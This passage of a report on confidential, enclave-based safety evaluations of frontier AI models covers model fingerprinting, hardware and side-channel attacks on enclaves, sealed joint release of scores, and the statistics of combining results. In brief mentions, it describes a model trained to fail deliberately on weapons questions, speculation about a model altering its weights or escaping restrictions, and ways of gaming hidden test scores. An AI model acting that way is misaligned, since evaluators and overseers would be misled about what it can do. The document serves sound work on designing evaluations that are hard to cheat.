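The paper also leaves unclear which version of the benchmark AVERI used. Its introduction names AIRR 1.0, but its description of the experiment attributes the hazards and grading criteria to AIRR 1.4. AVERI may have combined prompts from one version with criteria from the other, but the paper does not say so. The version matters to anyone comparing scores later, because a changed criterion can turn an acceptable answer into a violation. An organiser can prevent this confusion by recording the version and hash of both the questions and the grading rules at every visit.

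### What AVERI still had to take on trust

When Isaac and colleagues announced the pilot, they said that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but the technical paper lists three gaps in the evidence for that claim.

AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's proprietary code would run without being inspected by AVERI or restricted by the approved list. To put all of its code under the approved-list rule, Google would have had to rebuild the model's code from layers available in open-source libraries, which the team judged to be too much engineering for the project.

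The system software was not fully reproducible either. The enclave's operating system is open source, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so an outsider who compiles the same source cannot reproduce the same file. AVERI could compare the hash with Google's published value, but could not confirm that value by rebuilding the software.

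Finally, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. This is perhaps the most serious gap, because Google was also the model's developer and the cloud provider. Trask and colleagues argue that a user can trust an enclave if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against that user. That argument is much weaker when the cloud provider owns the model under test.

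The pilot still protected AVERI better than an ordinary interface with a promise not to log would have, because an enclave guards well against accidental leaks. The enclave gives less assurance against a developer that deliberately cheats. The non-profit in the opening case might accept these terms for its virology questions. The laboratory, which has classified material, would probably insist on an independent verifier and hardware that the developer does not control.

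NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, has an agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which data, models or tests must stay confidential, including for national security reasons.

### One model, several enclaves

The Gemini tests came close to a federated evaluation, since two evaluators tested a model of the same name one after the other. But the paper describes them as separate tests and gives no hash to show whether the weights were identical. An organiser needs that evidence to combine results from several tests.

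Before the first visit, the developer lists every file and setting that affects the model's answers and hashes each one. It then hashes the whole list to get a single fingerprint for the model, which it sends to every evaluator.

Each visit starts in a new, empty enclave. The initial attestation covers the software but not the weights, which arrive later. On its own, it would leave the same kind of gap as WhatsApp's configuration files. The measured software must therefore calculate the fingerprint from the files it receives and sign it together with the score. Each evaluator compares this fingerprint with the one it received at the outset, and after the last visit the evaluators can compare fingerprints with one another.

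| Item | From one visit to the next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, system prompt, filters, sampling settings | Identical | Together they make up the model under test |
| Code that runs the model | Identical | It can change the answers |
| Common enclave software | Identical, except for recorded security fixes | The evaluators can share one review |
| Memory key and random check number | New | Old memory stays unreadable, and nobody can reuse an old report |
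| Questions and test code | Different | They belong to the visiting evaluator |
| Conversations, caches, agent's notes | None carried over | They could reveal earlier questions or help with later ones |

The model and the enclave software should have separate hashes. If Intel issues a security fix after the institute's visit, the laboratory will want to install it, and doing so changes the software's hash. An unchanged model hash then shows that only the software is different.

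Starting a new enclave clears the memory, because the chip has destroyed the old key, but it doesn't clear the disk. If someone attaches the institute's disk to the next enclave and supplies its key, that enclave can read the institute's questions. The organiser should give each visit its own disk and delete the keys to the old one. Caches are also easy to forget. The programs that run language models often store the processed beginnings of earlier prompts to save time.

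Copies of the model with the same fingerprint can still give slightly different answers on different hardware, because chips may round numbers differently. The laboratory's machine may well differ from the ones in the cloud. Before the secret test begins, an organiser can check for differences by asking the model the same few dozen harmless questions at every site, with the randomness turned off. Large differences would suggest a faulty installation.

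### What a matching fingerprint proves

If the fingerprints match and the attestations are genuine, all three evaluators tested the same files. They still do not know whether the developer's customers will get those files.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the tested version very likely differs from the product, since the product has safeguards that the tested version often lacks. The organiser then needs a fingerprint of each version and an explanation from the developer of how one became the other. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes attestations about the properties of large models, which might eventually support such an explanation with evidence from the hardware.

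Even when the developer submits the finished product for testing, it can change the model the next day. Customers who use the model through an ordinary interface never see its hash. They could check that it is the tested version only if the public service also ran in enclaves that attest to the model's version, as Schnabl and colleagues proposed, or supplied proofs of inference.

A mismatch is also hard to interpret. It could come from extensive retraining, or merely from saving the same weights in a different file format. The parties then have to find out what the developer changed, and may have to repeat some tests.

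A fingerprint also cannot show whether the developer submitted its most capable version or trained the model to hide an ability. An evaluator can ask the test version and the public version the same ordinary questions and compare the answers. That would catch a swap for a much weaker model, but probably not a model trained to fail only at weapons questions.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help in testing very advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights or escape its restrictions, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But their procedure hashes each layer as it loads, so it would not detect a later change in memory. To detect one, the enclave would have to keep measuring while the test runs. Schambach and colleagues' system includes a component that measures applications at run time, but they built it to guard against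 dishonest administrators, not against the model itself.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since late 2025, researchers have published several attacks on the enclaves that these tests depend on. The best known, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), used a device placed between the processor and memory of current Intel and AMD servers to record the encrypted traffic. The device cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000.

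The weakness is in how these processors encrypt memory. To protect large amounts of it, they use a method that can encrypt the same data to the same result again, which reveals repetitions. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys, including one used to authenticate an Intel machine's attestations, with which they could sign false ones. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own while running the work without any protection.

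Since the TEE.fail attack, it is no longer safe to claim, as Trask and colleagues do, that even a cloud provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data.

The chip makers do not regard such attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that both companies had responded in much the same way to two similar attacks on an older type of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

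The makers' position is reasonable in ordinary cloud computing, because the cloud company guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its customers. In a double-blind evaluation, however, one side may need protection from the party with access to the machine. Google had that access in the Gemini pilot. In the opening case, the laboratory would have it, and the developer's weights would be at risk.

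Other attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes how a dishonest cloud company could read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD machines by changing the firmware that starts them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first generation of these processors. A machine with outdated, vulnerable firmware could then appear fully updated. Checking the reported version alone would not reveal this, so evaluators should refuse that generation of processors altogether.

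AMD does fix flaws that it considers within scope. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announces mitigations for a flaw that could let a dishonest cloud host interfere with a protected machine. AMD has also gone beyond its stated scope at least once. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates against an attack that requires physical access, while noting that AMD did not have to provide them.

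### Reading questions from memory patterns

Evaluators have particular reason to worry about side channels, which are indirect signs of what a computer is doing, such as its timing or pattern of memory use. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines what the operator of an Intel machine can learn about a protected virtual machine through side channels. Several of the researchers work at Google.

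Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks them up in a table. The table is encrypted, but the operator can observe which parts of it the processor reads and work out the words from that. *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts with over 90 per cent similarity across several families of models.

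This attack exposes what the evaluator wants to hide, and it works on the same type of Intel protection that the Gemini pilot used. Nothing suggests that anyone attacked the pilot this way. But Google operated the machine, and *Double Blind Evals* does not discuss side channels.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks if its programmers follow Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* calls the techniques known, documented and out of scope, and also recommends careful programming. *OTRO* defends against the leaks by making the tokenizer's pattern of memory use independent of the text. If the developer builds a protected tokenizer into the common software, all three evaluators benefit.

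To guard against physical attacks, the organiser has to control who can reach the machine. Chuang and colleagues describe two measures that some enclave operators are adopting. One checks that the hardware is in a secure data centre, and the other accepts only individual processors that the users know to be in safe places. In the opening case, the institute and the non-profit could choose a cloud company with no stake in the developer and approve particular machines there. For the laboratory's machine, the developer could ask for a sealed case, cameras and a representative with clearance in the room. These arrangements cost money and add to the negotiations, but a hash cannot replace them.

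### Models that need many machines

The Gemini pilot ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is much too small for the largest models. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a larger test, in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight H200 graphics processors. The account comes from Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

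In normal use, protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7 per cent. With tools attached for examining the model's internal computations, the slowdown was 33.4 per cent. Times for another model show where the extra delay came from:

| Set-up | Unprotected | Enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Step-by-step running, no tools | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Step-by-step running, with tools | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

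Normally, the graphics processor replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. The tools need to interrupt that sequence to copy out the internal values, so the main processor has to send the instructions one at a time. This requires many more exchanges between the two processors, and in an enclave each exchange must be encrypted. The table also shows that sending instructions one at a time slows the test more than the enclave does. It more than triples the running time even without protection, and using both the tools and the enclave takes almost five times as long as a normal unprotected run.

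Protection can also slow the model far more than the under 5 per cent that Trask and colleagues cite. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on one H200 and measured a throughput overhead of 63 per cent with one request at a time and 35 per cent with 64 at once. An organiser should measure the slowdown with the real model and a harmless test before scheduling the visits.

A machine with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of graphics memory. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least two such machines. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step. Every machine and every graphics processor in a cluster needs its own attestation, so four machines with eight graphics processors each would produce 36 reports for an evaluator to check. The evaluator also needs evidence that no unapproved machine has joined the cluster, since a single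 one could expose the questions or part of the weights.

The connections between machines carry the model's intermediate results, so they need encryption too. Encryption does not hide when the machines send messages, and the organisers of the 2024 pilot warned that the timing could reveal proprietary details of the model. An evaluator with its own machines in the cluster could observe that timing, so the risk is mainly to the developer.

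Google Cloud (2026) describes a protected platform for running AI that it built with Apple for Apple's private cloud service, working with Intel and Nvidia. The platform suggests that such systems can be built at scale, but it mainly has to protect users' data from the operator. A safety test must also protect the developer's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's code from the developer. Until clusters can do this, a developer whose model is too large for one machine may offer evaluators a compressed version, which would have a different fingerprint and might lack some of the original's abilities.

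## Agreeing the rules and releasing all results together

An enclave can keep the questions and the weights secret, but the four parties in the opening case still have to agree on how many attempts the model gets, which score counts as dangerous and who hears the results first. They should preferably do this before the first visit, when nobody knows which choice would suit them.

Other evaluators already set the rules before testing. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) puts protocol design and elicitation experiments before the scored run. NIST's *AITE*, a programme that tests AI models on data kept from their developers, published its evaluation plan in July 2026 and began testing in August.

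The agreement in the opening case might look like this:

| Item | Possible rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One fingerprint, frozen until the release | The evaluators test different models |
| Attempts | One scored run per evaluator, repeated only after a recorded technical fault | Someone picks the run they like best |
| Grading rules | Each evaluator logs a hash of its questions and grading rules before its visit | Graders decide borderline answers to fit a conclusion |
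| Danger threshold | For the non-profit's test, 120 correct answers out of 200 | The line moves once the score is known |
| Deadline | Ten weeks after the first visit | One slow site holds up everyone |
| Recipients | A named list for each result | The parties argue about access after bad news |
| Dropouts | The final report names every planned test, finished or not | A cancelled test disappears from the record |

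National measurement institutes have a similar rule about attempts. Under rules from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), they regularly measure the same objects to see whether their results agree. BIPM's *WG-MRA Guidance Document GD-3* allows each institute to contribute only one result to the reference value, usually the first it obtained.

The list of recipients needs the most negotiation. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the two parties only have to choose whether one or both receive the result, but with four parties, each result needs its own list of recipients. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A joint release need not be public either. The laboratory's exact score may be classified, so the laboratory might tell the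 others only whether the model passed the danger threshold.

### What people do with early results

If the institute tests the model first and its score gets out before the other two have started, the developer might want to patch the model and press the laboratory to test the new version.

In most large clinical trials, only an independent monitoring committee and its statisticians see the results before the trial ends. *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of the cancer drug sorafenib that released early data showing that the drug slowed the disease. Patients in the comparison group could then switch to the drug, so the final results could no longer show whether it helped people live longer.

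A quick patch may be right for a model's users, just as switching may have been right for those patients. But a developer can avoid the dilemma by copying the model, patching the product at once and leaving the test copy unchanged.

Early results might also influence the other evaluators. US regulators check medical laboratories by sending many of them test samples to analyse. The federal rules in *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories* forbid laboratories to discuss their results with one another before the reporting date. New York's Wadsworth Center warns that a laboratory could lose its certificate for doing so. In one case described by the US health department (HHS), the regulator's evidence included a spreadsheet showing one laboratory's 1998 results beside identical or nearly identical results from eight nearby laboratories.

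Seeing one evaluator's results early could influence the others' judgement, even though the three have different tests and would gain nothing by copying a score. If the institute reports an alarming score, the non-profit's graders may become stricter about borderline virology answers. If the institute finds nothing, the laboratory may stop looking for better prompts sooner. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical trials that change course partway through, warns that even speculation about early results can affect how researchers assess outcomes. It cites two reviews in which 76 and 60 per cent of such trials reported no safeguards against this.

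Measurement institutes prevent it by having the coordinating laboratory wait to check results with participants until all of them have submitted theirs and the laboratory has finished its own measurements (BIPM, *Guidelines for CCPR Key Comparison Report Preparation*, 2019).

Seeing disappointing results early can also lead participants to leave. In a Canadian trial of radiotherapy before surgery for rectal cancer, the participating doctors regularly saw interim results, which suggested no benefit. Fleming and colleagues report that the trial ended after only 125 patients, and it took another trial to settle the question. Under BIPM's *CIPM MRA G 11*, measurement institutes generally cannot withdraw their results, and under the GD-3 rules, a result must stay in the report once the first draft has gone out. Outliers stay in the report but do not count towards the reference value.

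The clinical evidence applies only partly here. Interim trial results are unreliable mainly because they come from few patients or a short period. In a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, deaths were 25 per cent more common with one drug in an early analysis, but only 2 per cent more common at the end. The institute's score, however, is complete when its visit ends, and nothing the laboratory does will make it more accurate.

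Three trials of keyhole surgery for colon cancer are a closer comparison. They published complete short-term results before anyone knew how long the patients would survive, and keyhole operations outside the trials then increased substantially. Fleming and colleagues object that a small loss in survival could outweigh the modest short-term benefits. A good virology score could mislead in the same way if people took it to mean the whole model was safe. A bad score does not have this problem, because a model that can help with serious cyberattacks is dangerous however little it knows about viruses.

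Early release can also help a study. *Releasing interim results from a randomised clinical trial* describes a trial that was close to failing for lack of recruits, so the researchers showed doctors the results from the first 151 patients. Recruitment rose from 7.3 to 10 patients a month, although other things may have contributed, since this is a before-and-after comparison from one trial. The researchers had decided to release the results before seeing them, and making that decision in advance is a good rule for an AI test too.

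### How much a score gives away

One score on a 200-question test reveals at most log₂(201), or about 7.7, bits, but repeated scoring can recover the answers. Someone who can choose every answer could change one at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. With yes-or-no questions, 201 scores would reveal the whole answer key. Better methods need fewer scores, but always at least 27, because the key contains 200 bits.

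*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a score without any knowledge of the subject. A contestant submits k lists of random answers to n yes-or-no questions and keeps the lists that score at least half. These match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote among them scores higher still. The gain over 50 per cent grows roughly as √(k/n). On a 200-question test, 20 lists should bring the score to about 57 per cent, 200 lists to 71 per cent and 800 lists to 86 per cent.

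Even if the tests run inside an enclave, the developer could submit models that calculate a random-looking answer from the text of each question, then combine the models that score best. It could do this without reading any of the questions. For a test of dangerous capabilities, it could combine the models that score worst instead.

A developer could also unintentionally mislead itself and others. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model that would each get half of all possible questions right. On a 200-question test, their scores will vary by chance, and the lowest will typically be six or seven points below 50 per cent. If the developer releases that version because it looks safest, the score understates what the model can do.

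Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put a limit on this kind of error. Let β be the chance that a new test gives a misleading result, meaning one that is off by more than some chosen margin. If the developer has already seen k bits of output from the test and may have used them to choose its next model, the chance is at most

2^k · β

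One yes-or-no result doubles the limit, a full score out of 200 multiplies it by 201, and three such scores multiply it by about eight million. This is the worst case, but a developer that ignores the scores when choosing its next model adds no risk. The formula shows why releasing less helps. One of the methods Dwork and colleagues propose answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy has reached a given value.

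Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The possible error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt applied the method to 1,785 submissions from a competition on judging photographs, and the ranking barely changed. But they found little overfitting in that competition to begin with, so contestants do not always exploit repeated scores.

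The Ladder is weaker against someone with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator should therefore count attempts per developer, not per model name.

These results support limiting attempts more strongly than they support a joint release. With one scored run per evaluator, the developer learns three scores whether they arrive together or separately. A joint release stops the developer from using the scores during the current round, but the developer can still use them when it builds its next model.

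### Sealing a score

Suppose the non-profit's score is 104 out of 200. The non-profit wants to keep the score secret for now but be able to prove later that it did not change it. A hash of the score alone would not hide it, because anyone could hash all 201 possible scores in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches.

The non-profit therefore adds a long random number to the score before hashing it. A number made from 128 coin flips has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer trying a billion billion values every second would need about ten trillion years to test them all.

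1. When its visit ends, the non-profit writes down its name, the model's fingerprint, the score and a new random number. It publishes only the hash of all four.
2. The other evaluators do the same. Nobody reveals anything until all three hashes are public.
3. On the release date, each evaluator publishes its score and random number, and everyone else recalculates the hash to check them.

The non-profit cannot later claim a score of 94, because it would need another random number that gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one if the hash function is sound. The non-profit's name in the hashed data stops another evaluator from copying the hash and later opening it as their own result. The fingerprint ties the score to one version of the model.

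A sealed score can still be wrong or dishonest. If a program grades the answers inside the enclave, the enclave can calculate, seal and sign the score itself. If people grade the answers outside, as in the Gemini pilot, the enclave could seal the model's answers when the run ends, and the evaluator could seal its score after grading. The graders could still hear rumours before the evaluator seals the score, so the agreement should set a short deadline for grading.

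The seal also doesn't hide the score from the non-profit's graders, who know it from the start, so the rules have to bind them as well.

### The last party to reveal

On the release date, one party has to reveal its score first. Suppose the institute and the non-profit reveal theirs, and the laboratory reads both and then refuses to reveal its own, perhaps because its ministry ordered it to or because it is embarrassed that its result looks so unlike the others. The laboratory can't change its score, but it has learned two results without sharing its own.

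Cryptographers know this problem from flipping a coin by telephone. Anna seals a bit, 0 or 1. Ben names a bit, and Anna then reveals hers. If the bits match, the result is heads. Anna knows the result before Ben does, so if she wants heads and sees tails, she can hang up. If Ben then flips a replacement coin himself, Anna gets heads three times out of four.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages can remove this advantage completely. If the two always agree when both are honest, then in any procedure with r rounds of messages, one of them can shift the other's result by at least

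1 / (8r + 2)

That is 10 percentage points with one round, 1.2 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred. More rounds reduce the advantage but never eliminate it. Cleve extended the proof to larger groups in which at least half of the members may cheat. Chung, Guo and colleagues explain in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that the difficulty arises because a party can stop early.

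The proof also applies to scores. If Anna and Ben could reveal two sealed numbers perfectly fairly by exchanging messages, they could do the same with two random bits and so flip a fair coin, which Cleve showed to be impossible. The evaluators therefore need something more than messages between themselves.

One remedy is a trustee who collects all the scores and random numbers in advance and publishes them together. A law firm or a standards body could do this simply and cheaply. But the trustee can read everything early, and a thief or a dishonest employee could too. If the laboratory's score is classified, the trustee also needs clearance.

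The parties can instead encrypt all the results with one key and split the key into shares. For example, suppose the key is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. Three parties each receive a point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but one party alone can't, because lines through its point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve instead of a line can require three or more shares to find the key. Real systems use a different arithmetic, in which the shares give no hint of the key's size.

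The number of shares needed determines who can cheat:

| Shares handed out | Shares needed to open | Parties who could open early together | Parties who could block the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With four parties, any two acting together can either open the results early or block their release, however many shares are needed to open them. This agrees with Cleve's limit, because two is half of four. If the organiser is independent of the others and takes a fifth share, the scheme can withstand two dishonest parties.

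An enclave could also collect the results and release them together when the last one arrives or the deadline passes. The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a similar arrangement for two parties, in which the enclave runs a plan that both have signed and gives each party only the outputs assigned to it. In MLCommons' prototype for hospitals, a program in an enclave enforces the owner's rules for using data. The program could in principle enforce a release rule too.

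The host controls the enclave's power and network, so it might be able to receive its own copy of the results and then cut off everyone else. The host could also try to bring the deadline forward by changing the machine's clock. The organiser should therefore choose a host with no stake in the results, keep encrypted backups and use a source of time that the host can't alter.

A contract may be enough for a few well-known organisations. The laboratory's hash is public, so if it refuses to reveal its result, everyone can see that it has one. Refusing would damage its reputation, and it might lose its place in the next evaluation. I still expect a developer with a great deal at stake to prefer a split key.

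### When a finding cannot wait

The main objection to a joint release is that a severe finding should not have to wait for the slowest site. If the three visits run one after another and the institute goes first, its result waits four weeks, three for the laboratory and one for the non-profit. If the visits run in parallel, it waits one week, plus any delay at the laboratory.

How much the wait matters depends on whether the model has been released. If the developer is holding it back until all the results are in, a four-week wait may do little harm, although someone could still steal the weights or misuse the model inside the company. If the public already uses the model, the delay could be hard to defend. Unlike patients in a clinical trial, the people whom a cyberattack would harm have not agreed to take part.

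*Data sharing among data monitoring committees and responsibilities to patients and science* (Chalmers, Altman and colleagues, 2013) gives a strong example of the harm secrecy can do. Five trials in different countries were studying how much oxygen to give very premature babies. Too much can cause blindness, and doctors feared too little might increase deaths. In 2006, the chair of the British trial's monitoring committee wrote to the other committees, hoping they could help one another. He received no reply for several years.

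In late 2009, the US trial shared results showing slightly higher mortality with less oxygen. The committees whose trials were still recruiting checked their own data separately and found no reason to stop. In 2010, the Canadian trial refused to contribute to a combined analysis, citing the risk of premature disclosure. The British and Australasian committees went ahead without it, combining their own data with the published US results. They found clearly better survival with more oxygen, and both trials stopped recruiting.

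The committees had agreed in principle to share data if necessary, but had not decided when it would be necessary. The case also shows that results that each look harmless can be worrying when combined. In an AI test, three scores just below their danger thresholds might together deserve a warning that no single evaluator would give. That warning could come only from someone who can see all the scores, or from an enclave with a rule for combining them.

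The usual practice in clinical trials is less strict than a sealed release, because a monitoring committee sees the data throughout. Fleming and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health also allows exceptions to confidentiality for serious adverse events. An AI evaluation could appoint a similar committee of two or three people with the necessary clearances. The committee could judge unexpected findings that a fixed rule would not cover, but its members could also leak every score.

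Researchers can also overreact to interim data. In a trial of two painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease, the researchers in charge stopped the trial against the monitoring committee's view after looking at the interim data. They also announced concerns about the heart risks of one of the drugs, naproxen, although chance could easily have produced the excess of heart problems. The public reacted strongly against the drug. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, recommends that all parties accept the rules for stopping early and depart from them only if unexpected findings change the overall balance of benefit and risk.

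A preset alarm is consistent with this advice. Suppose the non-profit sets its alarm at the danger threshold, 120 correct answers out of 200. A model that would get 55 per cent of all such questions right has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching 120 by luck. Raising the alarm to 130 cuts that chance to about 0.3 per cent, but a model whose true ability is exactly at the danger threshold would then set it off only about 9 per cent of the time. An emergency alarm can reasonably be set above the danger threshold because the full score will come out at the joint release.

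An alarm reveals some information about the results whether or not it goes off. If everyone thought it had a one-in-ten chance of going off, no alarm after the visit reveals about 0.15 bits, and an alarm reveals about 3.3 bits. Both are well below the 7.7 bits of a full score, but the remaining evaluators can still infer from an alarm which way the results are going, which is a reason to send it to as few people as possible.

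| Release rule | What gets out early | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Strict joint release | Only that a visit has ended | A severe finding waits for the slowest site |
| Preset alarm to all parties | Whether a score passed the alarm line | Later evaluators may adjust their work |
| Private notice to the developer | A severe finding, to the party that can fix it | The developer may withdraw or try to replace the test copy |
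| Private notice to a government | A severe finding, to a party that can demand action | The developer may guess the result from the government's questions |
| Hard deadline | All results sealed by that date | A late evaluator finishes its test knowing the other scores |

For the opening case, I would combine several of these rules. A score above the alarm line would go privately to a named person at the developer and another in government, but not to the other evaluators. The developer could then restrict or patch the product immediately, while the test copy stayed frozen for the remaining visits. The government contact would make it harder for the developer to ignore the warning. All other results would stay sealed until the last visit or the ten-week deadline, whichever came first. An evaluator that missed the deadline could still report its result, marked as finished after the release.

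Measurement institutes also have a way to warn of a likely mistake without revealing a result. Under BIPM's *CCL GD 1*, a coordinator who notices an outlier before the first draft asks the institute that reported it to check its work, but gives no figures. An enclave could send the same kind of message when an agent fails every task, since a broken tool is a likely cause. The agreement has to include the rule for sending it, or evaluators could claim "technical faults" to repeat runs they dislike.

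### If someone drops out

US medical laboratories that fail to take part in a test receive a score of zero, with limited exceptions, under the federal rules in the eCFR. The same penalty would benefit an AI developer, because a zero on a danger test makes the model look harmless. If the developer withdraws, the report should list the missing result as a failure to show that the model is below the danger threshold.

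The developer should not bear the blame when an evaluator withdraws. If the non-profit runs out of money before its visit, the report should list virology as untested and give the reason. Otherwise, readers who see good results from two of the three planned tests may assume the model is safe. The organiser could also name a replacement evaluator in advance, though few organisations are likely to have a suitable secret test ready.

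Any party can leave before the first visit without affecting the results. After that, leaving should not cancel a score that an evaluator has already sealed. As soon as each visit ends, the parties should deposit their scores and random numbers with the trustee, or encrypt them under the split key, so that the others can open a result even if its owner has left.

A party may also leave without saying so, for example by delaying a signature or switching off the enclave it hosts. The agreement should therefore treat a missed deadline as a withdrawal unless the organiser accepts the reason in writing. The organiser should make that decision before opening any scores.

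## Combining scores from tests that nobody else may see

Once the parties have opened their sealed scores, the developer and any regulator will want to know what the scores mean together. Suppose three evaluators like those in the opening case report new results. Evaluator A tests virology, Evaluator B cyberattacks and Evaluator C weapon design. Each counts a success when the model completes a dangerous task. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three set the danger threshold at a success rate of 25 per cent.

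| Evaluator | Successes | Tasks | Success rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 200 | 15% | 10% to 20% |
| B | 20 | 50 | 40% | 26% to 54% |
| C | 24 | 400 | 6% | 4% to 8% |

Pooling all the tasks gives 74 successes in 650, or 11.4 per cent. The mean of the three rates is 20.3 per cent, and the highest rate is 40 per cent. Only the highest rate is above the threshold, so whether anyone raises an alarm depends on the rule used to combine the scores.

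### What each rule measures

The pooled rate is the model's chance of success on a task drawn at random from all 650. C's test has 62 per cent of the weight because C wrote 400 of those tasks, while B's test has 8 per cent. These weights depend on how many tasks each evaluator had the resources to write, which is unrelated to danger. If C finishes only 100 of its tasks before the deadline and the model succeeds on the same share of them, the pooled rate rises to 16 per cent, although the model is no more capable.

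The mean of the rates shows how the model does on an average test. The tumour challenge also weighted every institution equally, but its hospitals all set the same task. Here the tests cover different risks, and a model's weakness in virology does not make its skill at cyberattacks any safer. The mean is also easy to lower, since adding a fourth evaluator whose tasks the model always fails would bring it down to 15.3 per cent.

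The highest rate shows whether the model crossed the threshold in any subject, which is what someone deciding on a release needs to know. But it favours noisy results, because small tests produce extreme scores more often than large ones, and B's test is the smallest.

None of the three rules allows for difficulty, although a score of 40 per cent on an easy test may be less worrying than 6 per cent on a hard one. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, which included two public sets of hacking tasks. One model's success rate was 67.5 per cent on the 79 tasks of Intercode and 10.5 per cent on the 40 tasks of Cybench. Pooling the two sets gives 48 per cent, which is far from the model's rate on either.

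Anyone can read the tasks in Intercode and Cybench to see why the scores differ, but B's tasks are confidential. Each evaluator therefore has to set a threshold for its own test in advance and explain it as far as secrecy allows. The organiser can then check whether any score has passed the threshold for its test.

Even a pass can mean different things. In another part of the exercise, which tested agents on fraud and leaks of private information, an agent passed some tasks by refusing them and others by completing them safely, and France's institute found the overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret. When tested in French, the two agents had nearly equal pass rates on fraud (44 and 45 per cent) but not on privacy (57 and 24 per cent).

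For the hacking tasks, Seah and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which groups tasks by benchmark and estimates all the groups together. Such models usually pull noisy results towards the average. A simple version applied to the three evaluators moves B's estimate from 40 to about 37 per cent. The calculation needs only the counts, which the evaluators release anyway. But it assumes that the tests measure similar things, and a low virology score is a poor reason to lower an estimate for cyberattacks. Three tests are also too few to show how much scores normally vary from test to test.

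### Error bars when tasks come in groups

B's interval comes from the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar tasks:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a success rate p of 0.4 and n = 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 26 to 54 per cent.

This formula assumes that the tasks are independent. B may have built ten practice networks and written five tasks for each, so that an agent that gets into a network has a good chance at all five. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such tests, a method from the social sciences:

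SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the score on task i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. The sum is over every pair of tasks within a group. It grows when those tasks tend to succeed or fail together, and stays near zero when they don't.

Suppose B's agent solved 5, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 tasks on the ten networks. The total is still 20 successes, but the standard error rises to 12.3 points and the interval widens to between 16 and 64 per cent, which now includes the threshold. If the agent had solved all the tasks on four networks and none on the other six, B would in effect have only ten observations, and the interval would run from 10 to 70 per cent. With so few groups, the formula also tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

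Miller applied the method to real tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, the two differed by only 10 per cent.

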